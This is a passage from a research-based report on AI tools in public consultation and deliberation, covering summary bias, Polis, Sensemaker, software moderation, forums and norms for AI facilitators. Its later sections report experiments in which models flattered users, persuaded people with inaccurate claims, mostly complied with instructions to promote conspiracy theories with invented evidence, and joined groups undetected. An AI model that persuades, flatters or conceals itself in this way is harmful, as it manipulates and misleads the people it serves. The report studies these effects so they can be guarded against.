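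Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. When Claude Sonnet 4 summarised a whole debate at once, the typical score was 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.17 for a speaker in the middle and 0.22 for the last (calculated from the published regression). Phi-4 and Gemma 3, two smaller open models, favoured the last speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 showed only a slight preference for early speakers, which is consistent with the absence of an order effect in GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of the model.

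Early speakers in the European Parliament often speak for a committee or a whole party, so they may deserve some of their advantage in the summaries. But that can't explain why two models' summaries gave more weight to the end of the same debates.

Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not significantly reduce the effect of speaking order in any of them. With GPT-5, the instruction lowered the scores of speakers throughout the debate. By the same calculation, the score of a speaker in the middle would fall from 0.42 to 0.28.

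Summarising in stages worked better. The model first summarised each speech separately under fixed headings, including the speaker's position, arguments and proposals. It then combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on, before merging these into one summary. Sonnet 4's scores became 0.38 for the first speaker, 0.26 in the middle and 0.28 for the last, as the first speaker lost some detail and the others gained some.

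The smaller models needed the intermediate step. When Phi-4 merged the summaries of individual speeches directly, the last speaker's score rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the middle speakers' score stayed at 0.08. Summarizing in stages can also lose a minority's concern, as might happen if wheelchair users were scattered across a hundred discussion tables. The parliamentary method reduces this risk at the first stage because it summarizes each speech separately, so speakers don't compete for space.

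Staging did not help everyone. Speakers of languages with less text online were still less well represented than English speakers, even when the models worked from official translations. The Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mainly because the summaries left out more of what other parties' speakers said. They did not distort it more. Phi-4 showed the same tilt only with staging, because without it the model left out too many speakers for any difference to appear.

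### How Polis finds groups

A minority is easier to protect if the organisers know it exists. Polis, the platform that switches off direct replies, identifies groups from people's votes. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also add their own statements. The software uses the votes to place participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. It then divides them into groups by choosing several centres, assigning each person to the nearest one, and adjusting the centres until they stop moving.

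The 15 opponents of the high street closure could show up as a group in this way even if only one of them had written anything. The five disabled residents might not, because Polis would probably put them in the supporters' group if they voted with the supporters on everything except parking.

Polis's settings also limit it to finding between two and five groups (Gelauff, 2026). In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations, about three quarters of which ended with two groups. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations, usually upwards. Neither number is necessarily right, but an official who reads that a town has "two camps" should know that grouping the same votes differently might have produced four.

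Polis also decides which statement each person sees next. Under its standard formula, a statement that its first ten voters all supported gets 121 times the weight of one they all rejected, if both separate the groups equally well. Unpopular statements therefore reach fewer people. (A bug made all statements equally likely to be shown from March 2025 to July 2026.) Other ways of choosing what to report may represent participants better. Gelauff cites a randomised trial by Venkat (2024), in which participants felt that a method from voting theory represented them better than Polis's summary did.

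### Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas

Sensemaker, a tool from Jigsaw, writes summaries of such conversations. According to Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation*, a language model identifies topics and subtopics, sorts the statements into them, summarises each subtopic separately, and combines the results into an overview. The software chooses examples of common ground and disagreement using only the votes. It skips statements with fewer than 20 votes, because agreement among a few voters is poor evidence of broad support.

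Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county used both tools in February and March 2025 to plan for the next 25 years. According to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*, nearly 8,000 people took part and voted more than a million times. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* reports that they contributed 3,940 ideas, which Sensemaker sorted into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics. The average participant voted on only about 3% of the ideas.

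More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This is only weak evidence of a united county, because statements on Polis usually attract agreement. In Gelauff's data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People can also support better hospitals, more parks and lower taxes when they vote on each separately, yet disagree about which to give up.

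In surveys afterwards, 83% of participants thought the exercise would improve the plan, and 96% of local leaders found that the report helped them represent residents. Jigsaw also checked Sensemaker's summaries for invented content, both by hand and with language models. When the software ran again, it put comments in the same topics about 90% of the time. These are useful checks on errors and stability, but they don't measure omission, so the report could leave out a resident's unpopular idea without affecting any of these figures.

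### Norms for a fair summary

A summary should report proportions and make clear what they are proportions of. In Sensemaker's overview, "Arts and Culture (17%)" means that 17% of the statements concern the topic. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for the share of residents who want more arts funding. The effect of such figures on readers' understanding is untested. An experiment could give people summaries with and without them and ask them to estimate how many participants held each view.

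Sensemaker already links its sentences about common ground and disagreement to the statements behind them. Readers can use these links to catch misstatements and wrong attributions, though it is unclear how many would follow them. The links can't reveal omissions, because no sentence links to a comment that the summary left out. To find omissions, organisers could look for a summary sentence that covers each comment and list the comments that have none. Cunningham and colleagues have shown that a model can do something similar for speakers in a debate.

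To guard against order effects, organisers can summarise the comments several times, shuffling them each time, and look for views that appear in only some of the summaries. Jigsaw said in April 2025 that processing about 1,000 statements cost under a dollar, so even a small town could afford ten versions. Reshuffling is a sensible check but hasn't been tested as a remedy, whereas staged summarising has reduced order effects in an experiment.

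Finally, participants should be able to correct how a summary represents them. Polis doesn't even tell them whether a moderator has rejected their statement. The closest evidence that corrections help comes from the Habermas Machine, whose revised statements gave minorities more weight after group members had criticised the first draft. But those groups had at most five members, and every member was asked for a critique. In a consultation with thousands of participants, the people with the most time would send the most corrections, and an organised majority could send enough to outweigh everyone else's.

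Organisers could instead invite a few people from each group to check only the sentence about their own view. In the high street example, they would ask some of the disabled residents whether "accept it only if they can still park there" is what they meant.

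## What happens when software moderates deliberative polls and public forums?

Deliberative polls try to find out what people would think if they had heard the other side. A summary of a consultation can't show this, because it only reports what people said, and many of them wrote in without having heard the other side. Each small group in a deliberative poll used to need a trained human moderator, but since 2018 software has been able to do the job on the Stanford video platform, which prompts quiet participants. In a randomised trial in Finland, opinions shifted about as much with the software as with a human moderator. Other evidence for the platform is weaker, because it rarely separates the moderator's effect from that of the briefing, the experts and the agenda.

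### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin introduced deliberative polling in the 1990s. Organisers draw a random sample, typically 200 to 300 people for an in-person event, and survey their opinions. Everyone gets briefing material with arguments for and against each proposal. Over several days, the participants discuss the proposals in small groups and put questions to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. They then retake the survey. Nobody asks them to reach agreement, because the poll measures each person's final opinions and how much they changed.

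A small-group moderator is a facilitator with unusually strict rules. Under the guidelines that Gelauff and colleagues summarise, moderators encourage everyone to talk and make sure people talk to one another. They may not express an opinion, add outside information or take a show of hands. They also may not correct a false statement; the other participants or the experts have to do that.

Travel, venues, participants' pay and moderators' training make deliberative polls expensive. Even well-funded polls seldom include more than a few hundred people, according to Enríquez and colleagues. That may be enough to measure opinion, since a random sample of 300 estimates a percentage to within about six points. But some organisers want far more people to deliberate. Alice Siu, a colleague of Fishkin's, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that she dreams of "hundreds of thousands of groups all deliberating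 at the same time", which would require more moderators than anyone could train.

### Forty-five seconds each

On the Stanford platform, 8 to 15 people usually meet by video. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that the whole group can see. The software handles most of what a moderator would do:

| Task | What the software does | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out time | Ends each turn after 45 seconds and allows interruptions of 15 seconds | Fixed rule |
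| Drawing people in | Prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, and everybody if the room is silent for 20 seconds | Fixed rule |
| Covering both sides | Displays prepared arguments for and against, and puts the least-discussed one into some prompts | AI tracks which arguments have come up |
| Moving on | Polls the group when a member asks, and moves on anyway if a topic runs 20% over its time | Majority vote, then a fixed rule |
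| Handling abuse | Flags a suspect remark, asks uninvolved members about it and alerts a supervisor | Word list and AI score, then a person |

AI software also transcribes the discussion live. But no language model writes anything that participants read while they talk, since the prompts come from up to 20 prepared texts in each language. Generative models help draft agendas before the discussion, for experts to check, and can merge the groups' questions into a list for the panel afterwards.

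Good results from this platform are therefore evidence for a handful of fixed norms. They are little evidence about facilitators like GPT-4o in the city experiment, which composed every message itself. Because the platform uses fixed texts, it can't miscalculate a group's average or keep repeating one member's figure, as the facilitators in the charity experiment did. Its weak point is the agenda, because an argument that the organisers forgot will never appear in a prompt.

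The platform has made much larger polls possible. In December 2022, Meta used it to consult people in 32 countries about bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The organisers assigned 7,863 people to rooms, and human moderators would have had to cover 1,736 hours of discussion in 19 languages. But the average person spent about 2.4 of the five scheduled hours in a room (calculated from the platform's totals). Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that people who commit easily to an online event may also drop out easily.

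### Software against human moderators

The first comparison was between a Japanese poll on the platform and an earlier in-person poll on a similar topic. Participants in the two polls were about equally satisfied, and the developers saw preliminary signs that men and women took part more equally online. But the polls were separate events with different participants, so the comparison can't show what effect the software moderator had.

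The Finnish trial, by Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues (2024), is much stronger. It randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, on an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. The 266 people on the platform discussed drug policy and taxes on fuel and driving. According to Gelauff and colleagues, opinions shifted similarly in all three conditions. Comparing the two online conditions comes closest to isolating the moderator's effect, although the platform also adds a queue and timer. A trial in Nepal compared in-person meetings with an audio-only version of the platform, which 268 people used to discuss farm policy, and the results were mostly the same.

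Similar shifts of opinion don't prove that the discussions were equally good, because a group that only read the briefing can end up with the same average view as one that weighed the arguments. Comparing the transcripts, for example with the Discourse Quality Index, would be a more direct test.

Moving online may matter less than practitioners assume. In 2025 Nesta, a British innovation foundation, ran 36 workshops on AI in public services, half in person and half online, with the same 3.5-hour design. It found no evidence that meeting in person was better, though with 18 workshops of each kind it could have missed a modest difference. Gelauff and colleagues think something is lost online, because the platform hasn't reproduced the way people get to know one another over coffee and meals.

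### Who does the talking?

A visible queue gives everyone the same chance to speak, but people who ask more often still speak more. Kim (2025) measured speaking time in a two-day poll of young Americans on the platform in 2021 in *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation?* The 664 participants came mostly from colleges and weren't a random sample. Men spoke 34% longer than women on the first day and 54% longer on the second. White participants spoke 22% and 27% longer than others, and people educated beyond a bachelor's course spoke 30% and 54% longer than those still taking one.

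These gaps add up. Among bachelor's students who spoke at all on the second day, Kim estimates that women of colour talked for about 145 seconds and White men for about 283. The percentages are less certain than Kim's intervals suggest, because the model treats each second of speech as a separate random event. For the first-day gap between men and women, Kim gives an interval of 33% to 36%, but roughly 15% to 50% (estimated from the published averages) is more realistic given how widely speaking times varied.

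Even with the prompts, 61 of 589 people never spoke on the first day, and people with less education were more likely to be among them. Kim had no groups with a human moderator for comparison, so the software may still have narrowed these gaps. The designers tested a queue that gave priority to some speakers and found it slightly more equitable, but they preferred one that participants could easily follow.

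Participants who talked more did not clearly have more influence. Kim found that the opinions of the more advantaged participants did not necessarily sway the others, so speaking time alone is a poor guide to who dominates.

### 962 Americans discuss the climate

In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report on America in One Room: Climate and Energy, one of the largest polls held on the platform. In September 2021, a nationally representative sample of 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups. A second sample of 661 people from the same survey panel only answered the questionnaires.

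Between the two surveys, participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. On many of these questions, Republican support rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Democrats became more favourable to new nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for giving up oil and gas.

The comparison with the second sample is more informative, because it allows for ordinary drift between surveys. The researchers combined the 27 most polarised questions into a score from 0, the most favourable to climate action, to 10. Their regression shows how far people moved:

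| Score before | Typical change, participants | Typical change, comparison sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 5 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| 8 | −1.6 | −0.4 | −1.1 |

A sceptic who started at 8 therefore moved about 1.6 points towards climate action, but roughly a quarter of that shift would probably have happened anyway. The parties came closer together mainly because Republicans moved.

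Participants also learned more about the climate than the comparison sample did. Their agreement with four statements about climate change rose too, most among sceptics. The researchers call these statements factual, but one predicts that unchecked warming will threaten human life within a century, so agreeing with it is partly a judgment about the future.

A year later, people who had deliberated were more likely to want a Democratic Congress if climate mattered to their vote. There was almost no such link in the comparison sample. Fishkin and colleagues conclude that deliberation can make people vote on the issues. They also report that participants rate the platform at least as highly as events with human moderators, but those ratings come from different projects.

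### The moderator, the briefing or the agenda?

The comparison sample got no briefing, heard no experts and didn't meet for discussion, so the sceptics' extra 1.1 points measure the effect of the whole event. If reading the briefing at home would have moved them by 0.9 points and the discussion added only 0.2, the results would look the same. Participants also had to give up much of a weekend, while the comparison sample only filled in questionnaires, so the two samples may have differed in ways that weighting didn't correct.

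A Norwegian poll on the platform dealt with that last problem by having two groups discuss different topics. Each group served as the comparison for the other's topic, so the analysis included only people who had turned up to deliberate. But both groups had the same moderator. To learn about the effects of moderation, researchers have to vary it while holding the topic and material constant, as in Finland, or vary one of its rules at a time. For example, the platform skips some prompts at random, which let Gelauff and colleagues show that prompts make people ask to speak. Researchers could test the 45-second limit just as easily by giving some rooms a longer one.

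The agenda's effect is harder to isolate because everyone at an event shares the same agenda. When nearly every answer moves in the same direction, the evidence may favour that side, or the organisers may have chosen stronger arguments for it. The climate poll's organisers tried to balance the briefing and the panels. A stricter check would be to have two teams, ideally with different sympathies, write briefings independently and see whether participants reach the same views with either one.

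The choice of moderator may change who takes part. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a preregistered survey experiment that told people about a deliberation and randomly attributed tasks such as moderation to a human or an AI system. People were less willing to join and expected a worse discussion when AI was involved, an effect the paper calls the "AI penalty". If people who distrust AI decline the invitation, the participants will not be representative even if they were invited at random. Organisers can measure this by inviting some people to a human-moderated version and comparing who accepts.

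### Written forums

In a written forum, people can join whenever they like, and many post an opinion without replying to anyone. In *Supporting Online Discussions*, Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) tested two remedies on adhocracy+, an open-source public participation platform. They recruited 1,356 people in Germany for a simulated citizens' assembly, which discussed either assisted dying or restrictions on alcohol sales for ten days in July 2024.

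The first remedy was a pop-up window that showed people a comment from the other side and asked whether they wanted to reply. A language model, much smaller than those behind chatbots, classified each comment as for or against. To find out whether the AI mattered, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version that picked comments at random, and others to a forum with no suggestions:

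| Average | AI picks an opposing comment | Random comment | No suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments written per person | 12.7 | 13.0 | 9.2 |
| "Participants responded to one another" (1–7) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| "The opinions were diverse" (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| Satisfaction with the discussion (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Both kinds of suggestion led people to write more and feel that others were responding. Only the AI version scored significantly higher than the plain forum on diversity and satisfaction, but it didn't differ significantly from the random version on any of the four measures. Without the random version, the researchers might have credited the AI with an effect that came from asking people to reply.

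The classifier's mistakes may explain part of this, since it was right about 74% of the time on a standard test. In an evenly divided forum, a random comment would come from the other side half the time, so the two versions may have shown people fairly similar comments. A more accurate model might do better. The published statistical tests also treat people in the same discussion as independent, which understates the uncertainty.

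In the second remedy, the software highlighted three "top comments", chosen either by a predicted quality score or at random. Neither version changed how much people wrote or how civil and well reasoned they found the discussion. Civility ratings had almost no room to improve, since the plain forum already scored 6.8 out of 7. Early results from an analysis of the comments suggest that both versions raised quality in the discussion of assisted dying. If this holds up, participants' ratings did not reflect an improvement in the comments.

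More moderation can also make a forum less credible to its participants. In a Singapore experiment, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation* (2019), people on lightly moderated forums saw the resulting policy as more legitimate, and one another's claims as more valid, than people on heavily moderated forums did. Both findings are about perceptions, so a forum that tolerated false claims might still score well on them.

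The evidence on deliberation.io so far comes mainly from the people who run it. *DELIBERATION.IO* (Pei, Enríquez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open-source platform made of modules that organisers can combine to suit the occasion. Besides the Socratic dialogue, the modules include a live view of participants' preferences, rules for ordering comments and a tool that draws policy proposals together, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Its developers have used it with partners in the United States and Ghana.

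StateScoop reported that after the platform had run for four months in Washington, D.C., the city's technology office credited it with helping officials understand how residents feel about AI. That office had helped to build the platform, and officials might have learned as much from an ordinary comment form. Because the design is modular, the city could easily test this by switching on the Socratic dialogue for a random half of the residents who log in, then having officials rate the comments without knowing which group wrote them.

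## What happens when the AI system has an opinion or flatters its users?

Human moderators in a deliberative poll are not allowed to say what they think, and the Stanford platform shows participants only prepared texts. A chatbot, by contrast, can argue for a position or agree with whatever its user already believes. A model told to persuade can shift an individual's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, and a flattering one makes people more extreme and more certain of their views. Researchers know much less about what happens when those people then meet as a group, or when the model joins the discussion.

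### How far a model can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade people of a set position and gave it one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to moral values or supply facts. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points, while tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people had kept about 40% of the shift.

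The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers also had some models draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. In the open models they had trained for conversation, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

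The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but didn't persuade people any better. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to roughly 55 words per message and delayed its replies by a minute and a half, it did no better than the same debaters,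 who had by then received another eight hours of coaching. The model's checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

This suggests that a length limit would protect a group as well as make the discussion less tiresome. The limit would have to cover the number of messages too, because the facilitators in the charity experiment wrote about half of all the words even when they kept each message short. Relying on people to spot false claims looks much less promising, because in the experiment with the debaters, whether listeners thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

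Five to ten months later, the shift the models produced had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a group that votes on the evening of the discussion decides before the effect fades.

### Persuading people of true and false things

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a short dialogue with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The result encouraged people who hoped that evidence had an advantage in such conversations. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested that hope on 3,996 Americans. Each named a theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for it or against it. Belief moved as follows on a 100-point scale:

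| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

About nine in ten of the theories were false, so the first two rows show no advantage for the truth. In the third row, the instruction to be accurate weakened only the misleading side. In 15% of those conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory at all and often argued against it instead.

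Accuracy is not a complete safeguard, though, because a model can mislead with true facts by leaving out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, arguing for the theory raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Participants were poor judges of whether the model was misleading them. With the first model, they rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it (4.1 compared with 3.8 out of 5), and they rated the model as more collaborative when it argued for the theory.

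A developer's choices can make a large difference. Costello and colleagues also told four more advanced models to promote theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

### Agreeing with everyone

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied flattery in three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. After a brief conversation with a chatbot that agreed with them, people held more extreme views and were more certain of them. A chatbot that disagreed reduced both extremity and certainty. People preferred the chatbot that agreed and thought it unbiased, but thought the one that disagreed was highly biased. Enríquez and colleagues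 point out that the two were equally biased, in opposite directions.

Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of flattery, one-sided facts and validation. The one-sided facts made people more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. A norm that only forbids praise would therefore still allow the one-sided facts, which are more harmful.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how true facts can mislead even somebody who reasons correctly. Suppose Nora wonders whether closing a high street to cars hurts its shops. She thinks it equally likely that trade falls in 80% of towns that try it or in 50%, and rises in the rest. Her assistant responds to her worry by finding three towns where trade fell. If she takes them for a random sample, the odds of the gloomier possibility become (0.8/0.5)³, or 4.1 to 1, and her confidence in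 it rises from 50% to 80%. A sample with one fall and two rises would have lowered it to 20%. The paper reports a test of this idea using a game in which people tried to discover the rule behind number sequences. Those who used an ordinary GPT model grew more confident in their theories without being shown numbers that contradicted them.

Flattery can also affect how people treat one another. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the researchers link this effect to replies that seldom mentioned the other person or their point of view.

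But flattered people don't necessarily become more combative in a later discussion. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people prepared with a chatbot that opposed them, supported them or stayed balanced, and then discussed the topic with another person. Those whose chatbot had supported them used more agreeable language. Those whose chatbot had opposed them changed their opinions more, but trusted the chatbot less. An organiser who judged the preparation by how pleasant it was would therefore choose the chatbot that changed people's opinions less.

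### Five people and one assistant

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one person talking to one model. To see how the same influence could affect a group decision, suppose five residents will vote on closing the high street. On a scale from 0 to 100, their support is 35, 42, 45, 48 and 70, and anyone above 50 votes yes, so the plan would lose four to one. The evening before the vote, each of them consults the same assistant, which favours closure and raises each person's support by ten points. Their support is now 45, 52, 55, 58 and 80, and the plan wins four to one.

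If they had used five assistants with unrelated slants, some would have pushed the average up and others down. It would typically have moved by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, instead of ten. Independent slants partly cancel in this way, but that independence is lost when everyone uses the same popular assistant.

The group might still correct this in the meeting if somebody knows a fact the assistant left out. But a fact the assistant gave to everyone is more likely to come up, because any of the five might mention it.

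People also mistake repetition for confirmation. Enríquez and colleagues list "correlation neglect", or treating sources as independent when they aren't, among the obstacles to deliberation. If all five residents report three towns where trade fell, and the group counts these as separate findings, Nora's odds of 4.1 to 1 become 4.1⁵, or roughly 1,150 to 1. If they all mean the same three towns, the group knows no more than Nora did the night before. A facilitator could reveal the overlap without taking a side by asking, "Which towns were they, and where did you find them?"

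If the five assistants instead flattered their users, each pushing its user ten points further in the direction they already leaned, support would be 25, 32, 35, 38 and 80. The vote would stay at four to one against, but the gap between the lone supporter and the nearest opponent would grow from 22 points to 42. In a group that already agreed, flattery would move everyone the same way, much as a slant shared by all the assistants would.

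This is only a calculation, and real people would argue back. There is some evidence for its assumption that a slant carries over into decisions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people who talked to a politically slanted model shifted both their opinions and their budget allocations towards the model's side, whichever party they favoured.

### When the AI system is a member

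Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put language models into ten-minute text chats without telling the participants. The 905 people worked in groups of three on an ethical dilemma, a film plot or a survival exercise, in which they ranked salvaged items after a crash in the cold. Some AI members encouraged the others and sought consensus, and some questioned and disagreed. The table compares groups of two people and one AI member with groups of three people, in standard deviations:

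| Outcome | Supportive AI member | Contrarian AI member |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality, as raters judged it | +0.59 | −0.86 |
| How safe members felt to speak up | no significant change | −0.67 |
| Individual improvement on the survival exercise | no significant change | +0.85 |

Discussions with the contrarian scored worse on two measures, but people's answers moved closer to the experts' ranking. The raters scored discussions on engagement and on bringing ideas together, so a member who keeps objecting will probably lower the score even when the objections are useful.

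Disagreement may not fully explain the better answers. The exercise is well known, so the model may have learned the experts' ranking in training. People who worked with two supportive AI members also improved more than all-human groups did, which suggests that what the models had learned mattered. Repeating the experiment with a newly invented exercise would help separate the two explanations.

Participants identified only 31% of the AI members and mistook 28% of the human members for AI. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a related analysis of 786 people, found that people did no better than chance, although software could tell AI and human members apart from their messages. If a group's rules require AI members to identify themselves, the platform has to enforce this, because the other members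 can't reliably notice a breach.

AI members can have much more influence on a group when there are more of them. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had random pairs of players describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds and varied the share of AI players. With one AI player in eight, the group's descriptions became 8% more alike than in an all-human group, and the AI players tended to adapt to the people. With one in three, agreement fell by 23%, and the AI players supplied 61% of the words in the group's final vocabulary. With three in four, agreement recovered, but the groups described the shape the way the AI players did, listing triangles and squares, whereas the groups with one AI player in eight had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

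The AI players all ran on one model, so they started with similar descriptions, and they changed them less than people did. This is similar to the problem with the five residents. However, the game didn't involve beliefs or interests, and people may defend a political opinion much harder than their choice of the word "rabbit". *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), which is closer to a study of opinions, reports that people were easier to persuade after seeing a fellow listener, an AI, be persuaded. A group would be wise to count several copies of one model as one participant.

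### What the published rules ask

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under its 2025 editions, models should not steer users in pursuit of an agenda, including through selective emphasis or omission. On contested questions, they should by default describe the significant views fairly, in proportion to their support and evidence. They also shouldn't flatter users, and the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question.

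Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be even-handed, like professionals who serve the public. By default, Claude should not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but it should make the best case for most positions when asked. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so. Claude should also protect people's independent thinking. If it is influencing someone in a way it would be uncomfortable disclosing, the constitution treats that as a warning sign of manipulation.

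Published rules don't guarantee that an AI system will follow them. In the conspiracy experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theories in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to, and about 41% of its claims were false.

Enríquez and colleagues propose four principles for AI in democratic discussion. The AI should preserve people's agency, which rules out distorting information or pressing them towards a conclusion. It should encourage mutual respect without suppressing real disagreement. It should promote equality, so that no individual, bot or elite group dominates. And it should add to what citizens do without taking over the work of forming opinions and understanding others. They don't think openness is enough, because a manipulative system could be completely open about its methods. They also want facilitators to challenge people sometimes, but they don't say when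 a challenge becomes pressure. The persuasion experiments suggest that the number of claims the system makes is worth watching.

### Three norms for opinions

A norm against giving opinions would stop an assistant from openly arguing for closure, and it suits a facilitator that everyone has to listen to. But there also needs to be a rule about which facts the system selects. The three towns misled Nora even though the assistant gave no opinion with them, and the charity facilitators appear to have shifted money without recommending anything. A simple check is to ask the same question once as a supporter and once as an opponent, and see whether both get the same facts.

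Another norm allows an opinion if it comes with reasons and a label. Reasons let people check the argument, but they are also what makes models persuasive, and listeners were bad at spotting false ones. Labels seem to be weak protection. Hackenburg and colleagues note that marking messages as AI-generated has not been shown to make them less persuasive. This norm makes most sense where the system may know something the group doesn't, as in the survival exercise. The opinion should be short, and members could write down their own answers before they see it, which should at least preserve their independent judgments for comparison.

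Presenting the strongest case for each side addresses both slant and flattery, because Nora would hear about towns where trade rose. The cases must be similar in length. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so ten claims for closure and six against might move people about 1.2 points toward closure. This is a rough guide, since the estimate is a correlation. The system must also decide what counts as a side, and presenting two equally strong-looking cases would mislead people about a question the evidence has settled. None of these experiments compared the three norms in the same groups, so the choice between them rests on indirect evidence.

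### Correcting facts

Whichever norm a group adopts, there is a good case for letting the system correct factual errors. Suppose a resident says that a nearby town's shops lost 30% of their trade after a closure, but the council's report puts the loss at 3%. If the system stays silent to appear neutral, the group will weigh a false number. Corrections can work even after a model has misled people. In the first conspiracy experiment, participants who had heard the case for a theory then had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, and their belief ended up about six points lower than at the start.

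The system will sometimes be wrong too. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, 4% of the claims it made against conspiracy theories were false. It made about 12 relevant claims per conversation, so roughly one false claim appeared in every two conversations. A correction should therefore name its source and address one checkable statement, such as the 3% figure. The residents should decide whether cleaner air is worth a 3% loss.

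A system could still steer the group by correcting only one side's mistakes. To detect this, an organiser could ask people to mark the errors in a transcript without telling them which statements the system corrected, and then compare how many of each side's errors the system caught.

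## How could the effects of a norm be measured at scale?

Nobody has compared the rival norms for opinions in the same groups, and the experiments on facilitators tested several norms at once. The facilitator in the hiring experiment summarised, nudged quiet members and played devil's advocate, so we can't tell which of these raised the number of correct decisions. In the city experiment, GPT-4o had to draw people out and keep a tally, and one of these norms may have helped while the other did harm. Testing norms separately takes hundreds of groups, but free software now makes that affordable. Deciding what to measure is harder, because a facilitator can score well on most of the available measures without improving anyone's reasoning.

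### Switching norms on and off

A factorial experiment varies several norms independently. Suppose a facilitator could nudge quiet members in private, post a running summary, or argue against the emerging choice. For each group, the software randomly turns each of these three norms on or off with equal probability. This produces eight versions of the facilitator, from one that follows none of the norms to one that follows them all.

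With 784 groups, about 98 get each version, but researchers don't have to compare the versions one by one. To find the effect of the nudges, they compare the 392 or so groups that got nudges with the 392 or so that didn't. Summaries and counterarguments are about equally common in both sets, so they are unlikely to explain a difference. Researchers can use the same 784 groups to measure the effects of the summaries and the counterarguments. Three separate experiments of the same precision would take 2,352 groups.

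The design can also show whether one norm works only in combination with another. These invented figures give the share of groups that decide correctly:

| | No summary | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 30% | 30% |
| Nudges | 30% | 50% |

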